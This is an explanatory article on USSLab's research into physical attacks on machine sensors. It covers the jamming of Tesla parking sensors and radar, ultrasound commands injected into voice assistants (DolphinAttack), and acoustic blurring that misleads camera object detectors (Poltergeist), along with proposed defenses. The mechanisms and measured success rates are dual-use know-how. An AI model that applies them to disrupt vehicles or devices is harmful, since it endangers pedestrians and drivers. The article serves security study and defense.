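# Zhejiang University's USSLab and attacks on the sensors of self-driving cars and robots

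## The laboratory and the idea of attacking a sensor

The Ubiquitous System Security Lab, or USSLab, is a research group at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou, China. Its members study how sound, light and radio waves can make a machine's sensors detect things that are not there or miss real ones. A self-driving car steers using data from its cameras, radars and other sensors, and a robot arm uses a camera to locate the object it reaches for. A false reading can therefore cause a wrong movement even if nobody has tampered with the software. The lab's researchers tried such attacks on a Tesla and other production cars in 2016. In 2021 they tested an attack they named Poltergeist, both in simulation and on a phone camera in a moving car. More recently, they have tried attacks on robots that run on large AI models.

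### People and partners

USSLab belongs to the university's College of Electrical Engineering, and its best-known attacks begin in circuitry rather than code. The lab works mainly on the Internet of Things and embedded systems, the small computers inside other devices.

Wenyuan Xu, a professor at Zhejiang University, earned her first two degrees there and a doctorate at Rutgers University in 2007, according to the computing association USENIX. She also worked at the University of South Carolina. Her background is in wireless security, and she was among the first to find weaknesses in cars' tire pressure monitors. Xu now says she has "a particular interest in diving into the analog world", meaning the continuous voltages and vibrations inside a device before the device converts them to numbers.

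The USSLab projects on Xiaoyu Ji's page include false touches on phone screens, malicious signals that enter through a power supply, and Poltergeist, which combines sensor interference with an attack on the machine-learning model that processes the sensor's data. Chen Yan, a doctoral student at the lab in 2016, now advises students alongside Xu and Ji.

For the car experiments, the lab worked with Jianhao Liu of Qihoo 360, a Chinese internet security company. Yan, Xu and Liu (2016) presented the results in *Can You Trust Autonomous Vehicles* at DEF CON, a hackers' conference in the United States. The other main partner is Kevin Fu, who was at the University of Michigan for much of their joint work and is a co-author of *Poltergeist*. Fu and Xu had worked together before the Tesla tests on *Ghost Talk* (Foo Kune, Backes and colleagues, 2013), which used radio waves to put false audio into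 microphones from one to two meters away. The same team made implantable heart devices withhold pacing or deliver shocks at a similar distance in open air. The range fell to about five centimeters when the devices were in a salt bath that imitated a human body, so attack distances measured in a laboratory may not hold in other conditions.

### How a false signal gets in

A physical signal passes through several parts of a sensor before software receives it as a number. A transducer turns the signal, such as heat, light or sound, into a voltage. An amplifier enlarges the voltage, a filter removes unwanted frequencies, and a digitizer turns what remains into numbers for an algorithm to process. The order varies, and some sensors lack a filter. Yan, Shin and colleagues (2020), in *SoK*, describe this sequence as a "chain of blind trust" because each part processes whatever arrives as though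 it were valid.

A thermocouple is a simple example of the problem. It is a junction of two metals whose voltage varies with temperature. The voltage is tiny, so an amplifier has to multiply it. But the wires leading to the amplifier can also act as an antenna. If someone aims a radio wave at them, it adds a stray voltage to the real one, and the amplifier enlarges both. The number that reaches the software doesn't show how much of it came from heat. *Risks of Trusting the Physics of Sensors* (Fu and Xu, 2018) describes a case in which electromagnetic waves made a thermocouple's display show −1409 °F, 527 kelvins below absolute zero. A programmer could easily write a check that rejects such a temperature, but an error of ten degrees would be harder to catch because the false reading would look like any other.

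Fu and Xu wrote their column for a general readership of computer scientists. They mainly argue that good software practice does not solve this problem, because testing code, verifying it and signing its updates do not change the sensor's physics. They separate "advanced" attackers, who build special transmitters, from "opportunistic" ones, who need no equipment of their own. For instance, a music video with the right sounds in it can disturb a phone's accelerometer (a chip that measures acceleration) through the phone's own loudspeaker. Their remedies, mostly old engineering methods, are to design the whole system to tolerate a component that gives false readings, have sensors pass on evidence that software can check, and build circuits that resonate less. After one report of such a weakness, a manufacturer advised customers to mount the circuit board differently so that it would no longer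 vibrate at a troublesome frequency.

Fu's group, working with Xu, showed that sound could control accelerometers. IEEE Spectrum's *Smartphone Accelerometers Can Be Fooled by Sound Waves* reported that Patrick McDaniel, a security researcher then at Pennsylvania State University, rated the risk of that particular scheme as low but thought the wider habit of accepting sensor data unchecked was a big problem for the industry. These two opinions are compatible, and much of the later argument over the lab's work depends on which one a reader has in mind.

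Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2019), in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, put the difficulty more strongly, writing that the step from physical quantity to voltage "fundamentally cannot be authenticated". This seems right for a thermocouple or a microphone, which only receives. It is less clearly true of sensors that emit a signal and listen for the echo, because they can stop transmitting at random moments and treat anything they still receive as suspect. Yan and colleagues describe such defenses but acknowledge that a capable attacker may get around them.

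### What counts as a sensor attack

A sensor attack uses a physical signal to make a sensor give a false reading, without tampering with the software. Fu and Xu call this a "transduction attack".

Jamming means overwhelming the sensor's real signal with interference. Strong sound near the natural vibration frequency of a gyroscope (a chip that measures rotation) makes its output look random, and a drone that depends on it may then fail to fly properly. Spoofing means sending a crafted signal that the sensor registers as real, so that the reading looks normal but is wrong. In one demonstration, a toy car was controlled by tilting a phone, and researchers drove the car while the phone lay still by using sound to give the phone's accelerometer false readings. Spoofing is generally harder than jamming because the attacker has to know what a real signal would look like at that moment.

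Hacking a car's internal network is different from attacking its sensors. In 2010 Koscher and colleagues showed that an attacker who got into one of a car's control units could disable the brakes and stop the engine by sending digital commands. Cryptography offers some protection against forged commands because it lets the receiver check where a message came from, but it does not protect against a false measurement in an authentic message. Fu and Xu observe that a secure processor would put a valid signature on such a message.

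Stickers on a road sign are a closer comparison. They are the best-known physical form of an adversarial example, an input altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The camera records the sign accurately, stickers included, and the mistake occurs afterwards in the neural network. Yan and colleagues give a similar example in which someone blows hot air at a thermocouple with a hairdryer. The reading goes up, but it is accurate for the air near the sensor. They exclude such cases, along with altered signs, because a better sensor would not help.

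That boundary is sensible for people who design sensors, but it works less well for a self-driving car, where the two kinds of attack can be combined. Poltergeist uses sound to distort the image in ways chosen so that an object detector (a neural network that marks and names the objects in an image) would make particular mistakes.

### Putting the attacker into the equations

Yan and colleagues, who came from Zhejiang, Michigan and the Korean institute KAIST, wanted a way to describe all such attacks in one language. (The "SoK" of their title stands for systematization of knowledge, a label for papers that put a field in order.) They started from mathematics that sensor engineers already use. Each part of the chain has a transfer function *f*, a rule that gives its output from its input *x* and from whatever noise *n* has crept in. For a sensor with three parts the final reading *y* is

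y = f₃(f₂(f₁(x₁, n₁), n₂), n₃)

or, for short, y = f(x₁, **n**), where **n** lists the noise at every part. Under attack this becomes

y = f(x₁, **n** + **a′**)

and the new term **a′** lists the signals that the attacker has managed to add, part by part. Each entry has the form a′ᵢ = hᵢ(aᵢ). Here aᵢ is the wave that the attacker sends and hᵢ is the unintended route by which it enters the circuit. For the thermocouple, a₂ is the radio wave, h₂ describes the wire acting as an antenna, and a′₂ is the stray voltage at the amplifier.

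The change is small on paper. Engineers have always included noise in their equations, but they treated it as accidental, and here a person may have chosen it. The formula also gives a measure of the attacker's control, which is the gap between the reading the attacker wanted and the one the sensor gave. A smaller gap means better spoofing. The measure is less useful for jamming, since the attacker often has no particular reading in mind.

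Yan and colleagues then break every attack into steps. Injection steps get a signal into the circuit, and shaping steps turn it into something that survives to the end. For example, the lab's DolphinAttack of 2017 used ultrasound, which is too high for people to hear, to give commands to voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa. No microphone is perfectly linear, so its output contains a little of the input squared as well as the input itself. If two tones of frequencies f₁ and f₂ go in, the squaring creates new tones at f₁ + f₂ and f₁ − f₂. Both original tones can be inaudible while their difference falls in the range of speech. A filter further along removes the ultrasound, as designed, and lets the difference through. The software then receives an ordinary voice command, without the ultrasound that could have revealed the attack.

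In the paper's notation, that is "inject (sound) → intermodulation → filtering". One of the 2013 *Ghost Talk* attacks is "inject (radio) → intermodulation → filtering". The two attacks use different waves, and different components mix them, but the last two steps are the same. The model lets an engineer compare attacks on different kinds of sensors, and compare defenses by which step each one blocks. Blocking any one step is enough to stop an attack, because the attack needs every step in its chain.

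The authors also hoped the model could predict attacks, but their evidence for this is weaker. They show that someone with the model could have foreseen two 2017 attacks from work published in 2013 and 2015, but they argued this in 2020, when they already knew about the attacks. They did no experiments to test their two forecasts of new attacks, on magnetometers and accelerometers.

The model has a more awkward gap when applied to cars. In the survey by Yan and colleagues, the attacks on LiDAR (which measures distance by laser), cameras, radar and ultrasonic parking sensors all used signals within the band that the sensor is built to receive. A filter can keep ultrasound away from a microphone's amplifier, but a LiDAR cannot filter out the light it needs. Several of these attacks work by timing a false echo, and the researchers concede that their shaping steps do not yet cover that. The model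 also stops at the digitizer, so it leaves out the neural network that comes next.

In *SoK*, the lab's newer paper in the same genre, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) go somewhat further. They classify weaknesses by physical cause. A sensor may respond to the right kind of signal at a strength or frequency outside its design limits, as a microphone does to ultrasound. It may also respond to the wrong kind of signal. For example, laser light can heat part of a microphone, causing movement that becomes a voltage. The researchers also examine whole systems and conclude that neither sensor fusion (combining several kinds of sensor so that one can correct another) nor intelligent perception gives complete protection. They too leave out physical adversarial examples, and they acknowledge studies that cast doubt on whether laboratory attacks matter much in practice.

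### Petit's experiments and three questions

Other researchers attacked the sensors of automated cars before the lab did. A year before the Tesla tests, Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues jammed and spoofed a commercial driver-assistance camera and an automotive LiDAR, as they reported in *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors* (2015). They put the cost at under 60 dollars, which evidently excludes the laboratory instruments used to spoof the LiDAR.

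The researchers used light against the camera. A steady beam hid part of the scene, and sudden bursts upset the automatic exposure, in some tests for more than five seconds. The LiDAR measures distance by sending out a pulse of light and timing the echo, so a later echo means a farther object. The researchers exploited this by returning false pulses. With a real wall one meter away, they made echoes appear at 20 and 50 meters, and then made copies of the wall that they could move nearer or farther. They could not place a false object closer than 20 meters because their equipment took time to respond.

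All of this happened indoors, with nothing moving. Petit and colleagues expected similar results outdoors but had not tested this, and they did not test the range of the LiDAR attacks. They divide automated driving into three phases, "sense", "understand" and "act", and make clear that their experiments belong mostly to the first. Each phase suggests a question to ask of every later experiment, and their own results show that the answers can differ.

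1. *Was the sensor fooled?* The test is to compare its output with and without the false signal. For both the camera and the LiDAR the answer was yes.
2. *Was the AI fooled?* The software that interprets the readings may reach the right conclusion anyway, for example because another sensor disagrees. Petit and colleagues played dashboard footage to the camera from a tablet, and when they turned on a laser, the system's display stopped showing the car ahead. The LiDAR result was more mixed. Its software labeled the false walls as large unknown objects, and sometimes as cars, but it took one of them for three different objects within half a second.
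3. *Did the machine act wrongly?* Only an end-to-end test can answer this, one that follows an attack from the sensor to what the vehicle or robot does. Petit and colleagues had no access to a complete automated car, and left the question for future work.

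## The 2016 tests on a Tesla and other production cars

Unlike Petit's team, Yan, Xu and Liu had access to complete cars. For *Can You Trust Autonomous Vehicles* they tested a Tesla Model S and models from Audi, Volkswagen and Ford. They studied cameras, ultrasonic sensors (which measure short distances with sound) and radar (which measures longer distances with radio waves). They focused mostly on the Tesla because its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, relied on all three kinds of sensor. They left out LiDAR because not all carmakers used it.

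The researchers allowed themselves to study the sensors beforehand but not to touch the car during an attack. They did not try to maximize range, so the distances below are not upper limits. They presented the work in August 2016, three months after the first fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, when the system's safety was already in dispute.

### Ultrasonic sensors

A parking sensor sends out a short pulse of ultrasound and times the first echo. If the echo takes a time *t* to come back and sound travels at speed *c*, the distance to the obstacle is

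d = ½ · t · c

The half accounts for the sound traveling out and back. For an obstacle 2 meters away, about the farthest these sensors need to detect, the sound covers 4 meters at roughly 340 meters per second, so the echo arrives after about 12 milliseconds. The sensor ignores any echo after the first, since only the nearest obstacle matters when parking.

In laboratory tests, the researchers jammed eight models of ultrasonic sensor, each with a real obstacle in front of it. Some then reported "zero distance", meaning an obstacle almost touching the sensor, while others reported their maximum distance, meaning no obstacle.

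The difference seems to come from how a sensor decides what counts as an echo. The simplest design treats any sound above a fixed threshold as an echo. Under jamming, the sensor receives a loud sound as soon as it starts to listen, so it reports an obstacle at zero distance. Other sensors raise the threshold when the background is noisy, which prevents false alarms. Because jamming lasts through the whole listening period, these sensors treat it as background noise and raise the threshold above the level of the real echo, so they no longer detect the obstacle.

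The researchers opened one sensor of the second kind to check. Weak jamming raised the noise inside it but left the measurement correct, while strong jamming masked the echo. They could not do the same with the Audi's sensor because a custom chip handled all the processing.

All four cars behaved like the second kind of sensor. On the Audi, the researchers read the measured distance through the diagnostic port, and it went from 28 centimeters to the maximum when they switched on the jammer. The cars' use of a moving threshold is therefore an inference from their output, though a reasonable one. In the DEF CON talk, Yan argued that reporting zero distance would have been safer because the car would stop. Anyone with a jammer could then keep a car out of a parking space, but that is a much smaller harm than a collision. Yan also pointed out that, according to the Tesla's menu, the car would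 give an alert if a sensor could not provide feedback, but the team never saw one.

Jamming worked on the Tesla's parking display from 10 meters away, but the display only informs a driver, who can still look around. The more serious tests involved self-parking and Summon, a feature that moves the car with nobody inside. Jamming worked on these features from 20 centimeters with a weak signal and from 1 meter with a stronger one, and the car drove into obstacles it would otherwise have stopped for.

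Two of those obstacles were people. In one video, Yan stood in front of the car holding the jammer, and the car moved forward and hit him. In another, a colleague stood behind the car. It did not back into him with the jammer off, but with the jammer on it hit both him and the jammer, and it stopped only because the collision had broken the jammer.

In these end-to-end tests, the sensor gave a false reading, the software accepted it, and the car acted on it, so the answer to all three questions drawn from Petit's work is yes. But the researchers did not report the number of trials, so there is no attack success rate. They also did not explain why the range fell from 10 meters to 1 when the car was driving itself, although they used the stronger signal in both cases. The difference matters because someone 10 meters away could endanger a stranger, whereas someone 1 meter away is standing beside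 the bumper. In both videos, the car hit the person holding or standing near the jammer.

Spoofing was harder because a false echo has to arrive after the sensor's own pulse and before the real echo. If a car sends a pulse every 100 milliseconds and listens for 12, a false echo sent at random has less than a 12 percent chance of arriving in time, and cars also vary the interval between pulses. The researchers got around this by sending many false echoes in quick succession. On the Tesla and the Audi, the displayed distance changed although nothing had moved, and obstacles appeared where there were none. In most cases, though, the readings jumped about at random, and the team had little control over them.

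They also hid a car and a person from the sensors with cheap sound-absorbing foam. The foam had the same effect as jamming, but using it is not a sensor attack because it sends no false signal.

### Radar

Radar also works by echo, but radio waves travel at the speed of light. An echo from 2 meters away returns in about 13 billionths of a second, which is too short for the method that a parking sensor uses. Car radars therefore usually measure a difference in frequency instead. The radar transmits a wave whose frequency rises steadily, at a rate *m*. By the time an echo returns, the transmitted frequency has already risen a little further, and the gap *f* between the two grows with the delay. Since the delay is *f/m*, the distance is

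d = ½ · (f/m) · c

where *c* is now the speed of light. Movement also shifts the frequency of an echo, so a radar uses several rates of rise to separate distance from speed.

The team worked directly on the Tesla, without testing a radar on the bench first. The design of the car's radar was not public, so they began by measuring its signal. Then they parked the car 2 to 3 meters from a cart loaded with their equipment, and the Tesla's dashboard showed the cart as a car ahead. The displayed car vanished at once when they switched on the jammer and came back when they switched it off. They repeated this many times, with Autopilot on and off, and always got the same result. The attack worked over a wider range and angle with Autopilot on, perhaps because the system changes its detection threshold when it is tracking something.

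The researchers had no such success with spoofing. The radar is active for only a small part of each cycle, and they had not expected to hit the right moment. While varying their jamming signal, they "happened to observe" the distance of the displayed car changing at regular intervals, but they did not show that they could choose the distance.

Nothing moved during these tests. Yan explained that if the attack had worked on a moving car, the car might have hit equipment worth three times as much as the Tesla. The team made an object disappear from a parked car's display but did not learn whether Autopilot would have failed to brake. The jammer was on the object that it hid. Xu told Forbes that a jammer on the road could presumably hide the cars ahead of it, but the team did not try this. Forbes also reported a possible range of 20 meters for the radar attack, but the only distance in the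 white paper is 2 to 3 meters.

In a video from the talk, Liu showed a Tesla on Autopilot that began to drive with no car in front of it and then stopped for what he called a "ghost car". If the video shows what he described, it is the closest the team came to testing Autopilot in motion. But the white paper does not describe the test, and it is hard to give the video much weight without knowing the speed, the number of attempts or which sensor was involved.

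### Cameras

The detailed results for cameras come from bench tests, in which the researchers placed a camera in front of a printed board and shone different lights at one or the other. A visible laser blinded the camera completely for about 3 seconds when aimed straight at it, but had almost no effect when aimed at the board. A bright LED hid part of the picture when it lit the board and all of it when it faced the camera. Infrared light had no effect, which the researchers attributed to a good filter.

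A few seconds of laser light at close range also left a permanent black mark on the image, which could be fixed only by replacing the camera's chip. Yan told the audience that the damage was accidental.

The white paper suggests that blinding could make a car leave its lane or brake suddenly. But Yan said in his talk that when the team blinded the Tesla's camera, the car displayed a message asking the driver to take over, which he called "a relieving response". Reports that Autopilot handed control back to the driver therefore have a basis in the researchers' own account, though it is brief and spoken. Yan did not say how quickly the message appeared, or what the car did if the driver failed to react.

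The Tesla warned its driver when its camera was blinded, but carried on as if the way were clear when its parking sensors were jammed. Since any sensor can be overwhelmed, this suggests that the weakness lay more in how the car's designers had chosen to handle sensor failures than in the sensors themselves.

### Tesla, Petit and Xu on the risk

The researchers told Tesla about their findings in March 2016. The company thanked them, but told Forbes that it had not been able to reproduce "any real-world cases that pose risk to Tesla ..." and would not update its cars in response. However, Yan said after the talk that Tesla was looking into the issue and ways to reduce it, according to Business Insider's *Hackers show it's possible to 'overwhelm' Tesla's sensors* (2016).

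Tesla's reply was fair for radar, since the researchers had no evidence from a road either. It is harder to accept for Summon, a feature on sale to customers, which drove a car into two people. Tesla could still say that an attacker had to stand within a meter of the bumper, which makes the attack an impractical way to hurt someone. It could also say that nobody had harmed a driver, although the people most at risk from a car that parks itself are outside it.

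Petit called the study "interesting and good work" but wanted more evidence that the car would hit something. "You can't yet say the Autopilot doesn't work," he said. He was right about Autopilot as a system for driving on roads, but his objection goes too far if taken literally, because the Summon videos do show collisions. Yan said the team still hoped to run tests on moving vehicles. In *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues (2020) judged that both the ultrasonic and the radar attacks apply only to slow-moving vehicles.

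Xu was also cautious, telling Forbes that only "very highly motivated attackers, with budgets" could carry out such attacks. That is true of the radar attack as her team performed it, with equipment worth more than 200,000 dollars, though Yan thought a modified car radar might work for much less. The radar attack is also the one that might matter at speed. Xu's description does not fit the ultrasonic attack, which works only at parking speeds. The researchers' slides put the main components of their simpler jammer at about 25 dollars and the foam at 3 dollars a square meter.

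Craig Smith, who wrote a handbook on car hacking, said in the same Forbes article that carmakers should deal with jamming first because it takes the least skill and can still cause a crash. He also thought a car should stop when its sensors give seriously conflicting readings.

### Defenses

According to its abstract, the white paper covers countermeasures in both software and hardware, but the text contains none. A broken cross-reference appears where the section should be. Yan gave some countermeasures at the end of the talk. He wanted sensors to report zero distance when something jams them, and to flag abnormally strong signals. He also suggested having several sensors measure the same distance, and stopping the car when the system has too little confidence in its data.

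Two years later, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2018) gave a fuller answer, for ultrasonic sensors only, in *Analyzing and Enhancing the Security of Ultrasonic Sensors for Autonomous Vehicles*. They first strengthened the attack with a new spoofer that detected the sensor's pulse and timed its reply to match. It could therefore place a false obstacle at a chosen distance instead of making the reading jump about.

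They then proposed two defenses. In the first, the sensor slightly changes the shape of each pulse and accepts only echoes with the same change, so it rejects an attacker's standard pulse. In the second, one sensor transmits and several receive. A real obstacle returns echoes whose arrival times all fit a single position, and a false signal from somewhere else is unlikely to produce the same pattern.

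Both methods test whether an echo is genuine, so they seem best suited to spoofing, since jamming leaves no clear echo to test. A car can recognize that something is wrong when its sensor is jammed, but it still needs a safe rule for what to do next.

In *SoundFence*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2021) objected that the first defense would require carmakers to use special hardware, because many commercial sensors cannot change the frequency or strength of their pulses. (The Yan here is Qiben Yan of Michigan State University, not Chen Yan.) They proposed randomly varying the time between pulses instead. A real echo always follows its own pulse by the same delay, so the reading for a real obstacle stays steady. An attacker who expects a regular rhythm sends the false echo too early or too late, so the false obstacle appears to jump. Combined with a check on the shape of the echoes, this method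 caught more than 95 percent of abnormal readings with very few false alarms. Lou and colleagues tested it on inexpensive stand-alone sensors, so the figure may not carry over to cars. They also noted that attacks on moving vehicles were still rare, mainly because the attacker has to time each signal to the millisecond while the distance keeps changing.

### The sensors on newer Teslas

Tesla has since dropped two of the three kinds of sensor. It removed radar from the Model 3 and Model Y in 2021 and from the Model S and Model X in 2022, according to Fierce Sensors' *Tesla formally ditches ultrasonics for its vision sensing approach*. Electrek (2022) reported that Tesla began building the Model 3 and Model Y without ultrasonic sensors in October 2022 and planned to do the same with the other two models in 2023. Tesla replaced the ultrasonic sensors with a neural network that uses camera images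 to work out which space around the car is occupied. It presented the change as progress in computer vision, not as a response to attacks.

The new cars temporarily lacked the features that the team had attacked. Tesla's notice, copied in the forum thread *Tesla announced today that they are transitioning away from ultrasonic sensors*, listed parking alerts, automatic parking and Summon among the functions it would restore through software updates.

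On that timetable, Teslas built since 2023 rely only on cameras, so the ultrasonic and radar results of 2016 do not apply to them. The ultrasonic results still matter for the rest of the industry. *Cybersecurity Risk Assessment and Experimental Validation of Automotive Ultrasonic Sensors*, published in 2026, treats these sensors as a current concern, and its abstract describes a structured risk analysis under the industry's own security standards as "largely missing".

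The change also weakens security, because a car with only cameras cannot make the comparison with other kinds of sensors that Smith and Yan recommended. It can only compare its cameras with each other. Tesla explains in *Update Vehicle Software to Enable B-Pillar Blindness Detection*, a recall notice about the cameras in the door pillars, that its cameras' fields of view overlap and that software detects when one of them is blinded. That should help against a laser or a bright LED. It is less clear that it would help against an attack that distorts the image but leaves the camera working.

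## The Poltergeist attack in simulation and on a phone camera

*Poltergeist*, published in 2021 by Ji, Cheng and colleagues from the lab and Kevin Fu's group, describes an attack that blurs a camera's pictures but leaves the camera working. A blinded camera, by contrast, is easy to notice because much of the picture disappears. The attack aims sound at the motion sensors that help a camera hold its picture steady. The blur was meant to make an object detector miss an object, detect one that was not there, or mislabel a real one.

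### From sound to a wrong label

A picture blurs if the camera moves while its shutter is open, so many cameras have image stabilization. Inertial sensors (accelerometers and gyroscopes) measure the shake, and the stabilizer shifts the lens the opposite way or corrects the picture in software.

An inertial sensor contains a tiny mass on springs. When the device moves, the mass lags behind, and the sensor turns that displacement into a reading. The mass also has a natural frequency, at which small, regular pushes build up into a large swing, an effect called resonance. Sound near that frequency, usually too high for people to hear, can set the mass swinging while the device lies still. In Northeastern University's *There are ghosts in your machine*, Fu compares the effect to an opera singer shattering a wine glass with the right note.

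The swing is much faster than the shaking of a hand. But the sensor measures it only at intervals, and widely spaced measurements of a fast vibration can look like a slow movement or a steady one, just as a spinning wheel can seem to stand still on film. The stabilizer then corrects for a movement that never happened, which blurs the picture and causes the detector to make a mistake.

Ji's team took its method of controlling the sensor from a 2017 paper on accelerometers by Trippel, Fu, Xu and colleagues. In 2015, Son and colleagues had used sound on gyroscopes to make a drone crash. Poltergeist's new contribution was to show how a false sensor reading leads to a detector's mistake.

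### Three kinds of blur

Ji and colleagues needed to predict the blur that a given false reading would cause. Each point in a blurred picture is an average of everything that passes over it while the shutter is open:

B(i, j) = (1/T) ∫ X(i + u(t), j + v(t)) dt

Here X is the sharp picture, B is the blurred picture, and T is the exposure time, over which the integral runs. The functions u and v describe how far the picture has shifted at each moment.

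A false sideways or vertical acceleration *a* produces linear blur, which smears every point in the same direction over a length of (f/2d)·a·T², where *f* is the focal length and *d* the distance to the object. A false acceleration toward or away from the scene produces radial blur, which moves points along lines through the center of the picture. A point at a distance *r* from the center moves by r·a·T²/2d.

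Rotational blur comes from a false reading that the camera is rolling, like a steering wheel. If the sensor reports a rotation at speed ω, the picture turns through an angle

β = ωT

If the false rotation is 0.5 radians per second and the exposure lasts 1/30 of a second, β is about 0.017 radians, or roughly one degree. A point 500 pixels from the center of rotation smears by about 8 pixels, while a point at the center does not move.

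These formulas suggest that false rotation is a greater danger than false acceleration, although Ji and colleagues do not discuss this. For a camera with a focal length equivalent to 1,000 pixels, smearing an object 10 meters away by the same 8 pixels would take a false acceleration of about 144 meters per second squared, nearly 15 times gravity. The model leaves out the rotations that tilt a camera up and down or turn it from side to side, because they would bring in parts of the scene that a single picture does not contain. But at 0.5 radians per second, either rotation would shift the whole picture by about 17 pixels, however far away the objects in it are. Straight smears in a real camera may therefore come mostly from these omitted rotations.

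The model also assumes that the stabilizer corrects every false movement exactly, a simplification the researchers acknowledge. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026), a study of attacks on software that follows objects from frame to frame, refines this in two ways. A part that swings back and forth spends most of its time near the ends of the swing, so the picture shows a double edge instead of an even smear. Stabilizers that shift the lens can also move the picture by only about 1 to 3 percent of its width. In a picture 1,280 pixels wide, that is 13 to 38 pixels, enough to produce an 8-pixel smear.

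### Finding a blur that fools the detector

Ji and colleagues assumed that an attacker does not know how the detector works but can give it pictures and read the labels and confidence scores it returns. They chose blurs by Bayesian optimization, which meant testing some blurs, estimating from the results how the score depends on the blur, and using that estimate to choose the next blur to test.

To hide an object, the search looked for a blur that pushed the detector's confidence below its reporting threshold. To create one, it looked for a blur that produced high confidence where there was no object. To alter one, it looked for a blur that produced a new label over the same area as the old one. It also favored weaker blurs, which take less sound to produce, and kept the false acceleration and rotation within set limits. The paper does not give those limits, so a reader cannot check whether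 they were realistic.

An attacker at the roadside would not normally see the confidence scores from a passing car's detector, so they would need a copy of that detector, or one similar enough for the same blur to work on both.

### Results in simulation

The researchers simulated the attack by blurring existing pictures on a computer, without playing any sound. They used 200 pictures from each of two public collections of driving scenes, BDD100K and KITTI. They tested four academic object detectors (Faster R-CNN and three versions of YOLO) and the one in Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. They considered only people, cars, trucks, buses, traffic lights and stop signs, though Apollo's detector did not cover traffic lights or stop signs.

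Hiding an object succeeded in 100 percent of attempts, for every detector and every kind of object. Creating an object of any relevant class succeeded in 87.9 percent. Altering an object counted as a success if a relevant object became an irrelevant one, such as a car becoming a bottle, or the reverse. This succeeded in 95.1 percent of attempts.

The last two figures are averages over the four academic detectors, although the paper's summary presents them as covering all five. The researchers did not run those forms of the attack on Apollo's detector because it rarely reports irrelevant objects. When they tried to make the detectors misclassify an object as anything else, they succeeded 67 percent of the time on Apollo with one collection and 73 percent with the other, compared with more than 90 percent on the academic detectors.

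The rates were far lower when the attacker wanted one particular class. Averaged over the classes, they ranged from 17 to 46 percent for creating objects and 17 to 34 percent for altering them, depending on the detector and the collection. A false car was fairly easy to create, with rates between 58 and 91 percent. A false stop sign was the hardest, appearing in at most 5.5 percent of pictures in seven of the eight tests and in 16.5 percent in the other. Fu's example in the Northeastern article, a car that stops in a busy road for a stop sign that isn't there, therefore matches these results poorly. A car that brakes for a false truck or pedestrian would fit better.

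### The phone in the moving car

For the physical test, the researchers mounted a Samsung S20 phone in an Audi Q3 to stand in for the car's camera, and placed a speaker about 10 centimeters from it. They drove around a city at 20 to 30 kilometers per hour. For each attack they took a clear picture, calculated a suitable blur, played the sound and recorded five seconds of video. They later ran all 12 videos (1,800 frames) through Faster R-CNN.

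| Scene | Hiding | Creating | Altering |
|---|---|---|---|
| City lane | person: 98.1% | truck: 17.1% | car into bus: 81.4% |
| City crossroad | car: 100% | bus: 75.7% | car into boat: 54.4% |
| Tunnel | car: 100% | truck: 43.9% | traffic light into person: 15.0% |
| Campus road | car: 95.2% | person: 37.9% | car into person: 21.7% |
| Average | 98.3% | 43.7% | 43.1% |

The percentages are shares of frames, and the 1,800 frames came from only one video for each attack in each scene. Neighboring frames are almost identical, so if a blur hides a car in one frame, it will probably hide it in the next. The 98.3 percent is therefore closer to four successes in four attempts than to 590 in 600, and four in four would be unsurprising even if the attack normally failed one time in five. The averages for creating and altering are even less informative, since each combines several goals with widely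 different results.

The researchers also do not report how often the detector made the same mistakes in these scenes with the sound off. They used only Faster R-CNN, one of the two easiest detectors to fool in the simulation.

The test shows that sound can blur a real camera's pictures in a moving car, and that the blur can fool a detector. Ji and colleagues conclude that their simulated pictures represent real ones, but they support this with a single example, in which both the simulated and the real blur made the detector find a bench on an empty pavement. In a separate test of the sensor alone, they produced a false rotation reading of 0.5 radians per second from 1.1 meters away. They did not repeat the driving test at that distance.

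The experiment did not involve a self-driving car's own camera or measure driving decisions, so it did not test whether the attack would make a vehicle act wrongly. Poltergeist works only on cameras that have a stabilizer with inertial sensors, and it is not certain that self-driving cars use such cameras. The paper says they do, but its source is a Honeywell page about inertial measurement units, which vehicles also use for navigation.

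The researchers list the lack of an end-to-end test as a limitation and conclude that "it's not clear what products today are at risk". In Northeastern's article, Fu says that whether a car would run into a hidden object depends on many other things, including the car's software, though the headline is that he "can make self-driving cars hallucinate".

### Designed blur or heavy blur

Hiding objects worked so well that the search may not have been necessary. Any detector will fail if the image is blurred enough, and an attack that only needs heavy blur is closer to jamming than to spoofing.

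The paper contains some evidence for this view. In a preliminary test, the researchers applied ordinary Photoshop blur with randomly chosen settings, and a medium horizontal blur hid a car that the detector had found with 99.7 percent confidence. In the road test, they designed each blur for a single picture, but it kept hiding its target in nearly every frame as the car traveled some 30 to 40 meters during each video. A blur that had to match the scene closely would presumably have stopped working sooner.

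In a later experiment from the lab, however, sound alone rarely hid a stop sign from a detector. *TPatch* (Zhu, Ji and colleagues, 2023) combined sound with a printed patch that fools a detector only when the picture is blurred in a particular way. For comparison, the researchers aimed similar sound at a camera facing a stop sign with no patch. Even in the most successful run, the detector missed the sign in only five of 150 frames (3.3 percent). With a patch on the sign, the detector missed it in all 150.

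So heavy blur may hide a car in traffic but fail to hide a large, plain sign seen from close up. But the blur in this comparison was easy to produce, and nobody had optimized it to hide that sign. Finding out whether design helps hide objects would require comparing designed blurs with random ones of equal strength on the same objects, which *Poltergeist* does not do. Design surely matters more for creating a chosen object, since few blurs will happen to look like a bus.

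Zhu and colleagues also found that an attacker cannot produce every blur that a computer search selects, because sound of one frequency can disturb two of the gyroscope's axes at once. So they measured which blurs they could produce and designed the patch around those. With larger equipment, they hid a sign from a phone camera on a small self-driving vehicle from up to 6 meters away. They too tested only the detector, and left testing the vehicle's decisions for later work.

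### Later acoustic tests

*Adversarial Computer Vision via Acoustic Manipulation of Camera Sensors* (Cheng, Ji and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the Poltergeist work, adds attacks on two lane detectors, which find the markings that a car steers by. This brings the work closer to driving, although a misplaced lane marking is still an error in perception rather than a change in steering.

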